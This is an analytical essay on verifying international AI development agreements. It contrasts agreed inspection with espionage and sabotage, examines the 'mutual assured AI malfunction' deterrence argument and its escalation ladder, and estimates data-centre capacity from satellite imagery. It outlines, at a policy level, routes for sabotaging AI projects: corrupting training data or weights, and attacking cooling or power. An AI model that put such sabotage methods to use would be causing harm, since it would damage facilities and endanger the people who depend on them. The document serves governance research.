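# Espionage and Sabotage as Substitutes for Agreed Inspection of AI Development

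## Inspection by consent and the case for doing without it

Several proposals for reducing the dangers of advanced AI ask states to limit the size of the systems they build, test them before use, or stop building them for a while. A state that does so will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same, and checking this is called verification. A state can send inspectors or install monitoring devices with the other government's agreement, or it can spy. Spying needs no permission, and a government that dislikes what it finds can threaten to sabotage the rival project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument for relying on espionage and sabotage. It describes a deterrence regime called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the attempt.

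### How a frontier model is made

A frontier laboratory is a company or state body that trains the most capable AI models. Above all, it needs compute, the processing power that trains and runs those models. Compute requires specialised chips, data centres to house them and a great deal of electricity. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them less likely to cause harm. All three use the same chips, so a data centre looks much the same from outside whichever one it is being used for.

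The central event is the training run, in which chips process an enormous body of text and other data, adjusting the numbers inside the model at each step so that its output improves a little. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a set of files, and anyone who copies those files has the model. Engineers measure the size of a run in operations, or FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest runs at that time at roughly 10^25 operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "large-scale compute" to mean thousands of chips working for several months.

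Besides using more chips and data, laboratories improve AI by finding better algorithms, and this research can require very little hardware. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a laboratory that wants to push the frontier eventually has to test its ideas at scale, which makes it easier to detect.

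When the training run ends, the laboratory has a working model. Its staff test and tune the model, and often use it for the laboratory's own research, before any customer sees it. An outsider who waits for the release therefore learns about a new capability late, and may never learn about it if the laboratory decides not to release the model.

Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons for a government to worry about a rival's AI development. The rival might lose control of a very capable system, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and gain a military lead that leaves other states at its mercy. Both worries grow with what they call an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. They imagine a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. If all that labour sped up progress only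 tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. These figures are suppositions, but they explain why the months before release matter so much to a rival. A state that has promised restraint also has a more ordinary reason to worry, because it loses ground if the other side has made the same promise and is cheating.

### Looking with permission and looking without it

Consensual inspection means checking an AI project's conduct by methods that its government has agreed to and can still block. Inspectors might walk through a declared data centre and count the chips. Wasil and colleagues also include visits to chip factories, as well as interviews, audits of training records and possibly code reviews at the laboratories.

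National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and interception, used without entering the other state's territory. For example, a satellite can take infrared images of a suspected data centre, because large numbers of chips give off heat that is difficult to hide. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly, for nearly anything a state can do unilaterally, including rewarding whistleblowers and studying customs records. The term is narrower in arms control, where treaties have expressly authorised such methods, so a satellite can support an agreement as well as replace one.

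Espionage is secretly collecting information that the other side is trying to protect. For example, an intelligence service might use an undisclosed flaw in a researcher's phone to read a laboratory's internal messages, aiming to learn from them without changing anything.

Covert action is a government's attempt to change what happens abroad while hiding its own role. An intelligence service might, for instance, set up a front company to hire away the engineers a rival project most needs. Sabotage damages or degrades the project itself. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to disrupt Iran's nuclear enrichment without revealing that there was an attack. The AI equivalent would be hackers secretly corrupting a training run so that the finished model performs worse than its developers expected. Secret sabotage of this kind is also covert action, but sabotage can be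 open too, as when attackers knock out a data centre's power supply without much concern for who knows.

### Why a government might rely on spies

The plainest reason to do without agreed inspection is that rivals may never let inspectors in. An inspection thorough enough to establish what a training run is for may also reveal how the laboratory does it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, describes an ideal scheme as one that shows each side that the other is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. A general or a chief executive would understandably doubt that anyone can deliver this. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control in general is rare because the transparency that reassures one side can endanger the other. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of technical options, concedes that legal, commercial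 and sovereignty obstacles may stop an inspection scheme before any technical limit does. The politics is not encouraging either. President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI in general).

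Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, replies that new tools could make rules checkable without forcing states or firms to reveal their secrets. Such tools would meet much of the objection if they existed, but advocates of espionage cite their immaturity as a reason for their own approach. Hendrycks and colleagues call a treaty without verification mechanisms "toothless" because each side, fearing the other's secret work, would continue its own. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear inspection, where experts could tell one type of missile from another by measuring the neutrons it gave off. Any trained person can repeat such a measurement, but no instrument gives a comparable reading of the harm that an AI system might do. The contrast is fair for rules about a model's behaviour, but it has less force against rules about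 chips, which inspectors can count.

Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper, give probably the most careful account of how ready the verification tools are. They describe six layers: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that record data such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that a determined state could evade the layers that depend on chips and devices until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful because they think physical inspection of data centres can often replace technology that is not ready.

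That is a good answer to the engineering problem, but it makes up for immature tools with more access, which a suspicious government withholds. The complaint about tools therefore depends a good deal on the complaint about consent. Two governments could begin with manual checks and interviews if they were willing to open their data centres, and would have to wait for better tools only if they insisted on perfect confidentiality.

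Another argument for doing without consent is that AI development moves faster than treaty-making. Hendrycks and colleagues say an advantage of their regime is that it brings stability "without lengthy treaty negotiations", because states need only recognise the position they are already in. This slightly overstates the advantage, since they also recommend formal understandings that neither side will fortify its data centres against attack, and states would have to negotiate those.

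In Gan's model, a pause agreed by two countries becomes harder to enforce over time because their stock of chips keeps growing, which would let a cheat advance faster. The trailing country begins six months behind. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a leader that has stopped. After two years, with compute doubling every six months, it would need only 5.74 months. That is roughly the time available to detect the cheating and respond, and the shorter it gets, the more monitoring is needed to deter cheating. Once the time available falls below 6.89 months, in month 18.9 of the pause, the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start.

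Gan offers these figures as an illustration, not as an estimate of any real country's position. The mechanism is still general, but it does not favour spies over inspectors, because an intelligence service would face the same shrinking window as an inspectorate. Cheap, early detection helps, and the model does not show which of the two is better placed to provide it. To address the slowness of treaties, Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests building an incomplete system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

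### What consent adds

The main argument for inspection by consent is that both governments, and other countries, can examine the evidence it produces. Suppose a power meter at a declared data centre records more electricity than the declared work should need. Both governments can see the reading. The operator can explain that the cooling plant was faulty, hand over maintenance records, and let inspectors repeat part of the computation to check that it matches what the laboratory declared. Other countries can look at the same material and form their own view.

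Suppose the same suspicion rests on an intercepted message. The accusing government cannot publish it without revealing whose phone it is reading. The accused government cannot rebut what it has not seen, and allies have to take the accusation on trust. Baker and colleagues grant that national intelligence has precedents and may need nobody's cooperation, but call it "more adversarial" and "harder for third parties to verify". They say its effectiveness is unclear, as is that of whistleblowers and interviews. A government that turns to spies because the inspection tools are unproven is therefore relying on another unproven method.

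Consent also makes a refusal significant, because a government that has agreed to open a site commits a breach by keeping inspectors out, and the other parties may presume the worst. Without an agreement, they can infer little from a closed site, since laboratories are normally closed to outsiders.

Inspection also has a large gap, because inspectors go to places that somebody has declared or that they already suspect. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking the known ones. Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to check a ban on AI research reflects this by listing intelligence gathering alongside interviews, search warrants and resident auditors. Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, so that they "need not rely on espionage alone". Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that states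 will or should stop spying. The disagreement is over how far states can rely on espionage without inspection.

At the end of November 2026 the United States and China had no agreed inspection of AI development. In September they had set up a dialogue to exchange views and promised a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the passages from both governments in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) go no further. By mid-November the channel was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). On 19 November Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA reported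 that no written statement from the talks included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding also covers the use of AI in war, not the training of models. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe several ways the two countries might check each other's claims, but acknowledge that arrangements acceptable to both still need research and testing.

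### What a regime without consent has to show

A government that relies on spies and saboteurs instead of inspectors has to detect the relevant AI work, some of which needs only a handful of chips. It also has to identify that work correctly. Heat and electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, and a mistake could lead to an attack on a harmless project. The government then has to act before the rival finishes, and stop the work for longer than it takes to repair the damage.

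A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project hopes that the threat alone will restrain the rival. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour an internationally agreed halt, but they see the limited need for cooperation as an advantage of such a standoff. However, they think the standoff stays stable only while states can see well into one another's projects and can sabotage them, and they rate the risk of war under it as high.

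Whether any of this is lawful remains an open question, and the answer may differ between reading a laboratory's messages and burning out its chips. Intelligence agencies also work in secret, so if they are to monitor AI companies at home as well, someone must be able to oversee the agencies.

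## Mutual assured AI malfunction: the argument and its escalation ladder

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. Their case for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it, and that the projects that might build one are easy to spy on and disrupt. They conclude that states will disable any project that looks close to succeeding and that, because every government can foresee this, none will think the race worth running.

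### Why a rival's success would be intolerable

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* presents the opening claim as a dilemma. A state's rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of its superintelligence or loses it, so they have reason to stop the project even if they don't know which will happen.

Nuclear weapons normally protect a weaker state from a stronger one, because a country that would lose a war can still inflict unbearable damage on the winner. Hendrycks thinks superintelligence could remove that protection. In an interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), he suggests that AI could expose an enemy's nuclear submarines by making the oceans transparent, or lead to a breakthrough in missile defence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, put less weight on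 any particular weapon than on the ability to invent and field new ones faster than anyone else. They doubt that promises would help, and give the example that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

Some dangerous capabilities don't give a superpower this motive. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that AI with expert skill in virology would mainly help terrorists and other rogue actors. Superpowers share an interest in keeping it from such actors, so he expects them to cooperate rather than sabotage each other.

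The argument also depends on abrupt progress. The critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so it is hard to see how either could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion, in which AI research is fully automated, could turn a lead of months into an unbridgeable one. They distinguish this from present practice, in which AI assists human researchers. That distinction is getting harder to draw. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the reliance on AI coding agents may already be an early stage of such a feedback loop.

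The argument depends heavily on how much a recursion would speed up AI development, which nobody knows. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies are planning for one, and that no state can base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong. That is a good reason to watch a rival closely and prepare for the worst, but a weaker reason to attack, because an attack would do harm even if the recursion would have stalled anyway.

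### Why the authors think states can and will interfere

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the data centres frontier AI needs are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. Even if a government buried one, rivals could sabotage it during construction, and hackers and disloyal staff could still reach the finished facility. The supply chain for the most advanced chips is also so fragile that, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, powerful states could block it for months or years.

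Spying looks easier still. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that China could see nearly everything happening at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI by exploiting an undisclosed flaw in Slack, which the laboratories use for internal messaging. He added that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at these companies and that Beijing could pressure them through relatives in China, though he was not accusing them of being spies.

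These claims are about American laboratories. Hendrycks called the United States "basically an open book" and recommended that it improve its own ability to spy on programmes abroad, which suggests that he did not think both sides were equally vulnerable. A regime of *mutual* malfunction depends on roughly equal vulnerability. If China can see and disrupt American projects much more easily than the United States can see and disrupt Chinese ones, the threat of sabotage restrains the United States and leaves China freer to continue.

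Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments able to interfere would be willing to, because intelligence services and cyber commands need little encouragement. Spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it is their job even when the stakes are low. This is convincing evidence that states would prepare to attack, but weaker evidence that they would go through with it, since presidents and party leaders would make that decision facing the risk of war.

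If leaders on both sides do expect their rivals to wreck a project before completion, they have little reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, and Hendrycks expects countries to compete in other areas meanwhile, such as robotics, drones and chip manufacturing. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with their critics mainly over whether expecting sabotage would restrain anyone.

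### The strategies they reject

Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM with three other approaches. Under a hands-off policy, developers would face no testing requirements, AI chips could be sold to any buyer, and companies could publish the weights of advanced models. Supporters argue that restrictions would slow American firms and let China take the lead. Hendrycks and colleagues do not regard the policy as a security strategy because it would also give hostile states and terrorists the chips and models they need.

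"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it. If the major powers promised to pause once a model became good at hacking, a general who learned of such a model would see a useful weapon and suspect that the other side's general saw the same. This objection applies to promises that nobody can check, but not to the halt with inspectors and penalties that Barnett and Scher want.

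The remaining alternative is for one state to build superintelligence first and keep a monopoly on it. In 2024, as Rendall and colleagues recount, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks argued against this to Frazier and colleagues, saying that the American lead had shrunk too far to rely on and that a crash programme could not stay secret. Satellites would detect a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and people would notice several hundred leading researchers disappearing. China would then have the warning and the motive to stop the programme.

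Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing, but they do not think China is yet determined to reach superintelligence first. They want Washington to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. In September 2026 President Trump took the opposite view, declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, an American monopoly project might turn it into the determined rival that the project's supporters fear.

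### The rungs of the ladder

An escalation ladder orders hostile steps by severity. Hendrycks and colleagues begin theirs with espionage, through which a government learns what a rival project is doing and where its weak points are. Every later step depends on this intelligence, since saboteurs must find a training run before they can corrupt it.

Covert sabotage comes next. An insider, perhaps blackmailed by a foreign service, might tamper with training data, model weights or chip factories. Hackers might do the same from outside. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so engineers may blame a bug for a poor result. This reduces the danger of a crisis, but it also limits the attack's value as a signal. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the regime does not require the victim to know who was responsible, because the risk of sabotage discourages racing anyway. That seems right if the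 victim at least suspects sabotage, but a laboratory that sees only a disappointing training run will start another.

If secret methods fail, a state can turn to overt cyberattacks, for example on the systems that cool a data centre's chips or on the power plant that supplies it. Such an attack stops the chips, and everyone can see that it was deliberate. The attacker gives up concealment for a quicker and more certain effect, and the targeted government now has to respond publicly.

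Physical strikes on data centres or power plants are higher on the ladder. Hendrycks and his co-authors think these are probably unnecessary, and in the interview Hendrycks called them "pretty needless", since disabling the electricity supply would be enough. Barnett and Scher are more doubtful that leaders would go so far. Destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from present relations between the United States and China, and most historical sabotage took place in wartime.

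The top rung is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI or moves on to military confrontations it has already planned for. States could use it against a project they cannot reach by other means. A government that buried its data centre too deep for any missile to reach would still have ports, ships and cities to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it gave up hope of disrupting the leader or stealing its models.

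### Keeping the contest on the lower rungs

The authors do not expect this arrangement to remain stable on its own, and they propose several measures to keep any conflict small. The simplest is for governments to announce their escalation ladders. If Beijing already knows how Washington would respond to a recursion, it can recognise an attack on a data centre's cooling as a limited response to one project. Otherwise, it might mistake the attack for the start of a general war. Hendrycks and Khoja treat a recursion as the obvious red line that would justify disruption, and they expect continuing talks to define it more precisely.

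Siting data centres in remote places helps protect civilians. Hendrycks compares it with the nuclear practice of city avoidance, in which the superpowers aimed at military bases instead of cities. An attack on a desert power station that supplies only a data centre stops the chips. If the station also supplies a city, the attack shuts down hospitals too, and the pressure to retaliate is much greater.

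One surprising recommendation is that states should not harden their AI projects against each other. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that protecting American laboratories from a superpower would take many years and might mean dismissing all their Chinese staff, which would ruin their competitiveness. He also thinks such protection would make the world less stable. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Weak defences against milder attacks therefore help to prevent severe ones.

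This is in tension with another part of the same strategy, in which the Center for AI Safety wants laboratories to guard model weights like classified intelligence so that terrorists cannot get them. Barnett and Scher say that a regime of this kind needs security strong enough to keep out non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to get in. Such a level may exist, because a major intelligence service can do things that a criminal gang cannot. But anyone who finds a flaw in office software can exploit it, and a hacker who can corrupt model weights can often copy them too. As AI makes hacking easier for small groups, the gap in ability between them and states could close.

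Chip controls serve a different purpose. Governments would track high-end chips, monitor shipments and stop smuggling, much as they control the ingredients of nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues want these controls partly because deterrence works only on a government that weighs consequences. A rogue regime or extremist group with a large stock of chips might not care about threats from Washington or Beijing.

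States also need to separate dangerous projects from ordinary services, because a rival that cannot tell them apart might disable both. The owner of a harmless data centre therefore has a reason to let outsiders check it.

### From espionage to inspection

The proposal is only a partial substitute for inspection. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could eventually inspect data centres. It would examine a facility's code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was complying, so no foreign official would have to see its secrets. They admit that this is speculative. Hendrycks and Khoja add checks on the location of chips, and expect such measures to supplement espionage and sabotage in time. They write that deterrence can "mature into a system of international verification".

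The threat of sabotage would persuade a suspicious government to agree to inspection, because opening its data centres may be the least burdensome way to avoid an attack. The same threat would later enforce the agreement, since rival states could disable anything inspectors found in breach.

The account is coherent and avoids the weakness of an agreement that nobody can enforce. But Hendrycks and Khoja also say that only the minimal forms of MAIM can do without new treaties, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. A government could also respond to the threat by hiding its projects better instead of opening them to inspection, in which case the period of relying on spies might last much longer than Hendrycks and Khoja intend.

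Inspection need not end in a permanent ban. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that states might eventually accept an attempt to build superintelligence if several countries took part and there was a clear arrangement for sharing the benefits.

### Prevention in place of retaliation

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack first because the victim's surviving weapons would destroy the attacker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic study of the race to artificial general intelligence, expresses this as a threshold:

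V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here V* is the minimum gain that makes a first strike worthwhile. I is the cost of launching the strike, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. If, for illustration, I is 1 and D is 100, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of disarming the enemy needs to gain only about 12, while one with a 10 per cent chance needs to gain 910. Submarines and mobile launchers deter first strikes by making π small.

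The study finds no equivalent in the AI race. It assumes that whoever first builds a controllable system will dominate everyone else completely, leaving the loser no means to retaliate. If the winner loses control of the system, both sides are ruined.

Hendrycks and Khoja can accept most of this, because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which aim to prevent a capability from being developed. Sabotage lowers the chance that a project will ever be finished. If that chance is small enough, the project is a waste of money even if nobody punishes the state for attempting it.

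The change makes the regime much more dependent on intelligence. A nuclear power can wait to retaliate until missiles have landed and the attack is certain, but a state practising prevention has to act on an estimate of what its rival is about to build. Several critiques, including AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argue that outsiders may not be able to see enough to do this. Mutual assured destruction has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can move to a deterrence regime whose stability they can verify.

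### A forecast and a recommendation

This debate mixes a forecast with a recommendation. The forecast is that powerful states will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence whether or not anyone proposes it. The recommendation is that governments should build up their capacity for sabotage, announce it and organise their AI industries around it.

When challenged, Hendrycks has defended the argument as a forecast. He told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, and that China was not then discussing anything like it. He expected governments to reach this position once they believed that AI could transform their security within a few years. *Superintelligence Strategy* also denies advocating attacks. Yet Hendrycks recommended in the interview that the United States develop cyberattacks against data centres and the power plants around them. The title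 of his essay with Khoja calls deterrence "our best option", and the Center for AI Safety has published a statement that policymakers "must put this strategy into action". Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a bid for dominance can count as an act of war, which would change what a rival may lawfully do in response.

The two claims are compatible, since one can recommend preparing for an attack without recommending the attack. But the recommendation depends heavily on the forecast. When critics warn that MAIM could lead to premature strikes and miscalculation, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself, and that their proposals moderate a conflict that would happen anyway. If states would attack by default, announced ladders and remote data centres can only help. If states would otherwise have just watched a rival's progress anxiously, teaching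 them to prepare and threaten sabotage adds a new danger. The evidence for the forecast is mostly an argument about what a rational government would do if it accepted the view of superintelligence behind MAIM, and it is not clear how many governments accept that view.

### "Threat of Sabotage"

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that regards human extinction as a likely result of present AI development. In May 2025 they described four scenarios, one of which, Threat of Sabotage, closely resembles MAIM. They say they are considerably uncertain about how likely or stable it is.

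In the argument for mutual assured AI malfunction, stability depends on three conditions: visibility into rival projects, the capacity to sabotage them, and a long breakout time, which is how long a state needs to advance secretly from a tolerated level of AI to a decisive one. The time it takes to notice a breach and the time it takes to stop it must add up to less than the breakout time, so a state that detects a breach quickly can still fail if its sabotage is too slow.

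Governments could improve all three. To increase visibility, they could allow monitoring like that under the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. To lengthen breakout time, they could dismantle data centres and chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. They might also have to delete existing models, since a system that can already do AI research could make breakout very fast even with few chips. Barnett and Scher think it would be difficult to verify that a state had deleted a model.

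Sabotage capacity may be the hardest of the three to preserve. Each attack reveals a weakness that the victim can repair, so workable methods could eventually run out. Barnett and Scher ask whether there is a palatable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers", in which each side agrees to stay vulnerable to sabotage. They observe that, with enough such changes, the regime comes to resemble the internationally supervised system for halting AI that they prefer.

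They rate the risks of each scenario as follows, based on their own judgement. "Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
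| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

On these ratings, sabotage carries less risk of loss of control and lock-in than an American race for dominance, but no less risk of war. It also carries more risk of war than light regulation, because it slows AI down by threats. Barnett and Scher do not give sabotage a low rating for loss of control, because political stability alone would not prevent it. Even if the United States and China could credibly promise not to seek a decisive advantage over each other, both might hurry towards superintelligence for economic reasons and build something that neither could control.

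## What can be learned in public: satellite images, records and insiders who speak out

A threat of sabotage can restrain a rival only if somebody can see what the rival is building. People without their own satellites or spies can see a good deal of it through open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public or purchasable information such as satellite images, permits and trade records. The research organisation Epoch AI uses it to maintain a free database of AI data centres, which at the end of November 2026 covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment.

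### From cooling fans to megawatts

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data centre from a news story, a company announcement or someone else's database. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images of the county and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse.

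The cooling units matter most for the estimate because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. Analysts count and measure the units and their fans, then estimate their capacity from manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products. They divide the total by an overhead factor to get the power available to the computing equipment, since the cooling plant also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from seven towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The cooling water flow stated in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

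Permits and utility records help check what satellite images show. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications may include blueprints and the owner's name. Utilities also publish how much power they have agreed to supply. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst compared two substations of similar size at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. The local utility had given the capacity of one as 150 megawatts, so the analyst estimated about the same for the other, and a later utility announcement supported the estimate.

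Epoch AI says that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Where another figure was available for comparison, the cooling model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. This comparison makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the analysts had tuned it using the same figures. Company filings provide another check. In September 2025, images of Colossus 2, a newer site in Memphis, showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) notes that SpaceX's filing for its share offering put the first group of chips there at about 210 megawatts.

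### From megawatts to a training run

Suppose a site has 500,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that peak. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the site performs

500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations a day.

A run of 5 × 10^26 operations, about fifty times the size of the largest runs that Wasil and colleagues described in 2024, would take 29 days.

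Public evidence is unusually good for Stargate Abilene, a Texas site where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) lists eight buildings of 103 megawatts each. Nvidia rates the chips at up to 1,200 watts, but each needs about 2.1 kilowatts once its share of servers, networking and other equipment is included, so a building can power some 49,000 chips. Each chip does the work of roughly two and a half H100s, the older Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit. A building therefore holds about 125,000 H100 equivalents, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 127,000.

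| | Assumed site | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 500,000 | 1,019,000 H100 equivalents |
| Peak operations per second, each | 1.0 × 10^15 | 1.98 × 10^15 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 40% (assumed) |
| Operations per day | 1.7 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| Time for 5 × 10^26 operations | 29 days | 7 days |

Abilene probably has fewer physical chips, some 390,000, but it is four times as fast because each chip is about five times as fast as the assumed one. That speed is for arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. At 16-bit precision, the run would take about 14 days.

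Other assumptions matter less. An error by a factor of 1.4 in either direction gives a range of five to ten days. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI inferred from the pace of construction that the other two were working by November. If they were not, the run would take nine and a half days. The 40 per cent utilisation figure is a round number, and no outsider has measured the actual rate at Abilene.

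These times are getting shorter. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On the same assumptions, the run would have taken 73 days at the first Colossus in September 2024, when it had about 100,000 H100 equivalents, and would take five days at Colossus 2 in late November 2026. Developers use the extra capacity to train bigger models, so their largest runs won't necessarily get shorter. But a government that draws a red line at a fixed number of operations has less and less time to catch a rival crossing it.

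Construction gives much more warning. Builders began clearing land at Abilene in May 2024, and the first building was working by late September 2025. Public trackers can therefore see capacity coming more than a year ahead, but can easily miss its use. When Epoch AI updated its Abilene page on 1 November 2026, its newest high-resolution image was from 27 July. More than a dozen week-long runs could have started and finished between those dates.

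### What nobody can read off the roof

The calculation gives the time a run would take if it used the whole site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that a site may run below capacity or divide its chips among several tasks and customers. For example, Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all use Colossus 2. Companies often keep such arrangements secret.

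The Federation of American Scientists suggests using thermal images, which can now resolve details of about 3.5 metres and might show how much heat a building gives off. That could indicate how heavily the chips inside were being used, but not what they were being used for.

This is a serious gap for mutual assured AI malfunction, because its proponents' clearest red line is an intelligence recursion. Thousands of copies of a model writing code and reading results would use chips much as thousands of customers do. An outside analyst could tell that a site was large enough to host a recursion, but not whether one was under way.

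The analyst would not know the training method either, and so could not predict the model's abilities. Two laboratories can use the same amount of compute and get quite different models if one has better algorithms or data. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, whose 2024 assessment the Federation discusses, were therefore right to distinguish measuring a site from knowing what happens inside it, though they may have been too pessimistic about measurement.

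Some sites have also not been found. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 78, based on a comparison with estimates of all AI chips sold. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and could together hold a lot of compute. Scher says researchers can develop new algorithms on clusters of a few chips. Clusters that small are far too small for this method to detect.

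### China through the same method

Analysts have less public evidence about data centres in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100 equivalents. Analysts judged which buildings were operating by looking for water vapour above the cooling towers and for coloured smears where the fans had moved while the satellite took the picture. Local government notices helped them date the construction. For another site in the region, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, and it lists no permits or company disclosures among the evidence for its timeline.

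The bigger uncertainty is which chips are inside. Epoch AI assumes the VNET site uses Huawei's Ascend 910C and converts its 221 megawatts into 123,000 H100 equivalents. With the Nvidia chips used at Abilene, the same power would support about 273,000, so an analyst who measured the electricity perfectly could still misjudge the site's computing capacity by more than a factor of two.

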